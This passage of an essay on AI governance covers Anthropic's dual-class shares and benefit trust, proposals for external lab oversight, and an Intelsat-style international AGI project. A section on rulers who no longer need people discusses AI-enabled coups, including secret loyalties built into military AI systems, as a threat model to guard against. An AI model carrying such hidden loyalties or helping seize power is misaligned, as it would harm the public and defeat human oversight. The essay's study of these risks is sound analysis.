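| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

The votes of Anthropic's seven founders no longer depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

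A majority of the seven decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the Class A holders. This can hardly happen on a yes-or-no question when all seven vote, because one side must have at least four, but it becomes more likely if someone abstains or leaves.

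The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders left in the founders' company. If only three were left and decisions still took a majority, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote. Karnofsky called control by one or two people a dictatorship. The founders' arrangement gives control to more people than that, but it could end up very close to it.

After the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought up the ordinary shares could then replace only some of the directors each year. The trust's share has no expiry date, and its influence should grow once the founders' votes are gone.

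Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects three of the new board's seven directors on its own, while the founders and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. Most descriptions of the board give the trust four directors, which overstates what it can do alone. If the trust and the committee disagreed over an empty seventh seat, the board would be split three to three, and the chief executive would again have the deciding vote if the old tie-break rule still applied.

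Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on a nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. The trust's legal control of the board has therefore helped her gain a say over the director who gives the trust its majority.

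### Who can overrule the trust

The rules for overruling Anthropic's trust have changed as the company has grown. In 2023, lawyers describing the trust wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it and its powers. In late 2025, the charter, as reproduced in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required either 85% of the voting shares or a combination of 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest class of preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

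By early October 2026, loops could not find a clause in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The means of dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the October filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He lists this among his main takeaways but does not specify there how large a vote it takes or whether the same people could dissolve the trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

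If Mowshowitz is right, the check on the trust has moved from investors to people inside the company. Under the old 85% rule, founders with 50.1% of the votes would also have needed about 70% of the Class A votes. If employees have replaced investors in that role, the founders might need no support from outside the company.

This matters for Fried's judgment, made in June 2026, that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's. He understood then that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He liked this "kill switch" because trustees who feared it would not push investors too far. The same power held by founders and employees protects investors much less. It also weakens the trust when the public might need it most, which is when trustees think the founders are being reckless and the staff side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief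 executive in 2023.

The filing also provides for the possible loss of the trust's share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, that person could choose the directors, but the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

### The case for insulation and its critics

Anthropic tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares. It argues that a company building something this dangerous needs leaders who can refuse profitable requests, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the pressure on such leaders with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have had to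 sell even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic can consider such doubts, and Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to vote them out for doing so.

Founders who are protected from investors can also ignore them when they are right. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the same concerns at its annual meetings. Protecting founders from investors helps the public only if the founders have better judgment or motives than the investors, and the share structure doesn't ensure that.

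Critics complained about secrecy long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and asked the company to publish the trust agreement and announce any changes. It did not insist that the trust should have more power, and accepted that other groups might reasonably have power over it. The request is modest and hard to argue against, because outsiders cannot judge a safeguard without knowing who can remove it. Gadinis expects public trading to help, since investors will ask questions and the company will want them to trust it.

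It is harder to show that the trustees are independent by publishing documents. They own no shares, but the founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The current trustees' experience in global health, national security, economics and physics fits his description, but knowing when to challenge a chief executive may matter as much as technical knowledge.

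Trustees who want to challenge one have limited means. They cannot make everyday decisions, and if their directors ignore them, they can only replace those directors, and the replacements may not form a majority of the board. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, two of the trust's directors.

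Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since 19 November 2026, so the new structure has hardly been tested. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly. Fried thinks other companies might copy the model if it works for 10 or 15 years. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start their own AI companies, chose not to put such guardians above their investors.

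## Designing institutions for a world after transformative AI

Karnofsky hoped that research might one day lead a new state to try an unusual constitution, but he didn't connect this hope to AI. Other writers have since asked how to design good institutions for a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Research on what good institutions would look like

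Later in 2022 Rory Gillis defended research on "AI ideal governance", a subfield that Allan Dafoe had identified in a 2018 research agenda. Gillis wanted people to work out what institutions and norms should look like if AI development goes well, whereas most work on governing AI concerns what could go wrong. For example, a researcher studying private AI labs would begin by asking what a lab committed to safety would put in its constitution, rather than starting from current regulation.

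Gillis argued that the future people choose to aim for affects policy now. If people want AI to do only the dull jobs, developers should build systems that work alongside humans. If people would rather not work at all, a universal basic income matters more. He accepted that AI's path is too uncertain for a fixed plan, but thought that planning shows people what they want even if they never use the plan. He answered the old complaint that utopias force everyone into one kind of life by saying that a designer can specify institutions and leave private lives alone.

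One reader objected that such work would look strange and damage the reputation of AI governance, which was already struggling for respectability. Modern society would baffle a medieval European, and a world after transformative AI may be at least as unfamiliar to us. Serious researchers on the future of work, for example, would have to ask whether digital workers should be legal persons. Gillis replied that research on nearer questions need not seem strange. The reader agreed, but said that existing research groups already did that kind of work. Gillis then conceded that he had not taken the problem seriously enough, though he still thought they disagreed somewhat about its extent.

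The objection has since weakened somewhat. Newspapers now report on who can outvote whom at Anthropic, so studying how an AI lab is governed is no longer odd, though studying digital citizens still is.

### Voters who can be copied

A reader of Karnofsky's post raised one of the odder problems, which is that digital copies of people would make it much easier to add voters. Giving each person one vote has worked partly because adding voters is slow and expensive. Suppose 1,000 people have equal votes and one of them makes 1,000 copies of herself. If the copies can vote, her group has 1,001 of the 2,000 votes and wins whenever it agrees, so power goes to whoever can afford the most copies. The others could copy themselves too, but if everyone makes 1,000 copies, all the shares are back where they started and everyone has paid for the computers.

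Companies avoid this by attaching votes to shares. Someone who copies herself gains no extra votes, because she and her copies together own only what she owned before. But a rich person can buy a majority, and someone who owns nothing has no say. Shareholders who dislike this can sell their shares, but leaving is much harder for citizens.

Another option is one vote per original person, divided among that person and any copies. The copier's group keeps a thousandth of the total vote, and each member has about a millionth. This prevents the takeover but is hard on the copies. After living separately for 30 years, a copy might disagree with her original about nearly everything and still have about a thousandth of her neighbour's voting power. The rule also requires a reliable register of who was copied from whom, and it doesn't cover digital minds built from scratch.

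Some of the designs on Karnofsky's list would also need changes. An assembly drawn by lot from all 2,000 would give the copier's group about half the seats. Quadratic voting fails even if copies have to share their original's credits, because one person with 100 credits can cast ten votes on an issue, while 100 copies with one credit each can cast 100 in total. The number of credits needed for each vote would have to depend on how many votes the whole group casts.

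### Rulers who no longer need people

Copying threatens the rules for counting votes, but a wider worry is that governments could stop needing the people who vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that elections are only the visible part of what keeps states serving their citizens. States also depend on citizens to pay taxes, keep order as soldiers and police, and carry out decisions as officials. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the security forces, or the part of the population they come from.

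AI could weaken all of these checks. If most tax revenue comes from the profits of AI systems, a government has less reason to educate its people or help them prosper. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing its citizens much, and so has less need to listen to them. If machines do the policing and fighting, there may be nobody to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they put any pressure on it. The law may become too complex for people to use in their own defence if AI drafts and interprets it.

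None of this requires anyone to plot, since companies and ministries hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose out to the rest. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the deliberate version in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. Someone seizing power has always needed many others to help or at least stand aside, but a leader with AI systems loyal only to him could seize it without them. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts, or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup.

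A constitution can help prevent coups, for example by banning AI systems that are loyal to one person and requiring outsiders to check for hidden loyalties. A gradual loss of power is harder to prevent, because each step may be legal and popular. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Some critics doubt that AI will replace people so thoroughly. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need officials who can refuse orders. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technical progress. But even partial replacement would matter, because a ruler who needs a tenth as many soldiers has far fewer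 people to keep loyal.

The same thing could happen inside companies. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to resign, because the company could not run without them. Such threats will achieve less as AI does more of a lab's work, whichever side the staff are on.

### A constitution for the company

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Stanford political economist Andy Hall argues that AI companies should accept outside limits before their systems are powerful enough to defeat regulators and competitors. He draws on constitutional history. In the Roman Republic, the consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others. After 1688, the English Crown kept its promises to lenders because Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove the king. Frederick the Great of Prussia, by contrast, was tolerant and well read, but nothing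 required his successors to be like him.

Hall thinks Anthropic resembles Frederick. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude. The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it or retrain Claude whenever it likes. Hall therefore calls the document a policy statement. In his view, a real constitution would bind the company, which could not amend it alone.

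As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members, whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship by an AI company, by a government using AI, or by the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could vote to delay a release for 90 days pending independent review, and a formal petition by employees could trigger the same delay, but nobody would get a permanent veto. The company could not change the contract's terms by itself or dismiss whoever enforces it. Hall's precedent is the Oversight Board at Meta, which he has helped with the oversight of content moderation.

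Hall leaves founders to decide who appoints the members, how large a majority they need and how many employees must sign a petition. The choice of who appoints members matters most, because a board that the company chose would have the same problem as Anthropic's first trustees. The petition is the most interesting part, because a contractual right to delay a release would not depend on how badly the company needs its staff.

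The board also looks weak compared with Parliament in Hall's example of 1688. Parliament could make the Crown keep its promises because it controlled the money, while this board could only delay a release, go to court or warn the public. Hall answers that companies may gain from being constrained, as England did when lenders began to trust the Crown. A lab with real outside oversight might attract better researchers and more trust. A lab that feared falling behind could promise to accept the board's power once OpenAI and Google DeepMind had accepted something equivalent.

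### Intelsat as a model for an international project

Limits on companies do not settle which countries should control the most powerful AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines a possible model in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The paper defines AGI as AI that can match the best human workers at almost any economically valuable mental task.

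The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements, with votes in proportion to each country's expected use of the system. The US began with about 60%. A cap on the votes of later members kept its share above half, so nothing could pass without it. But for 14 kinds of important decision, the US needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European countries had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if 60 days passed without agreement, so the European countries could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

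In return for these favourable terms, the US promised to renegotiate. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share of the votes could not exceed 40% however much it used the system. The American company managing the network also had to hand management over to Intelsat by 1979. The US accepted these limits because it cared most about early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink.

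Forethought's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adapts this into a draft treaty but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Forethought admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that anything broader is feasible.

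Votes would follow ownership. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other members, including companies, which would get no votes. The US could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, what values to train into it, or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

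These numbers leave a serious gap, because whether the smaller members have a veto depends on which equity counts toward the two-thirds. If all equity counts, the nine founders have 67% between them, barely enough. Any one of the eight smaller founders could then block a major decision, assuming they held equal stakes and no other country voted with the founders. But if only equity with voting rights counts, and companies buy the whole 23%, the US has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. Only the separate requirement for the founders' agreement would then restrain it, and Forethought includes that requirement in its summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

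The plan includes other controls besides voting. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the US. If it proves technically possible, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted AI models, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with several members could stop the technology spreading at all, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Splitting up the encrypted models would partly address this, but it would not stop researchers from taking home what they know.

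Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Leaving some decisions until later is attractive, but Intelsat's precedent may not apply. Allies would start with more leverage than they had in 1964, because the US depends on them for advanced chips. But the US still needed other countries' ground stations when it renegotiated Intelsat in the 1970s, whereas after AGI it might need its allies far less, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will stop needing their own citizens.

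### Whether to design in advance

Hall and Forethought want designs early partly because the first arrangements may last. Lawfare cites an example from *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. After the plague, lords in Eastern Europe had the power to cap workers' rising pay and used it, while Western lords did not. Serfdom grew stronger in the East, and feudalism weakened in the West. AI might be a similar shock, in which small differences between institutions have very large effects. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* criticizes people for discussing how to build and align AI in concrete detail but saying little about how to prepare society for it.

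The same fear is a reason to be careful with new designs, since a bad one could last just as long. In an online discussion of institutions for dangerous technologies, one participant argued that the right tools depend on how easily others can copy the technology, how it fits into the economy and what people gain by deploying it. A designer working from first principles can't know this in advance. A newly designed institution also has no record of adapting while staying legitimate, an ability that *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) credits for the strength of civic institutions such as universities and a free press.

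Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour reforming institutions rather than treating the existing ones as fixed. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. If AI sped up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Someone who knows how trials work is better placed to answer these questions than someone drafting a constitution.

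But step-by-step reform has drawbacks too. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares American technology policy with software that programmers have patched too often. Each quick fix makes the next one harder, until they have to stop and rebuild the foundations. The US government has kept regulating technology with laws written for other industries and purposes, and Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to overhaul this approach and create a new expert agency.

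How much to design in advance depends largely on how much time there will be. If institutions have decades to adjust, reformers can try things and correct them. If they have only a few years, politicians will probably use whatever draft is available, so preparing several would be worth the small effort. Intelsat is some evidence that institutions can be designed quickly without much advance planning. When Congress committed the US to an international satellite system in 1962, officials had given little thought to how it would work, yet they reached an agreement with their allies two years later. But a mistake would have affected telephone calls and television, and the parties had already agreed to renegotiate.
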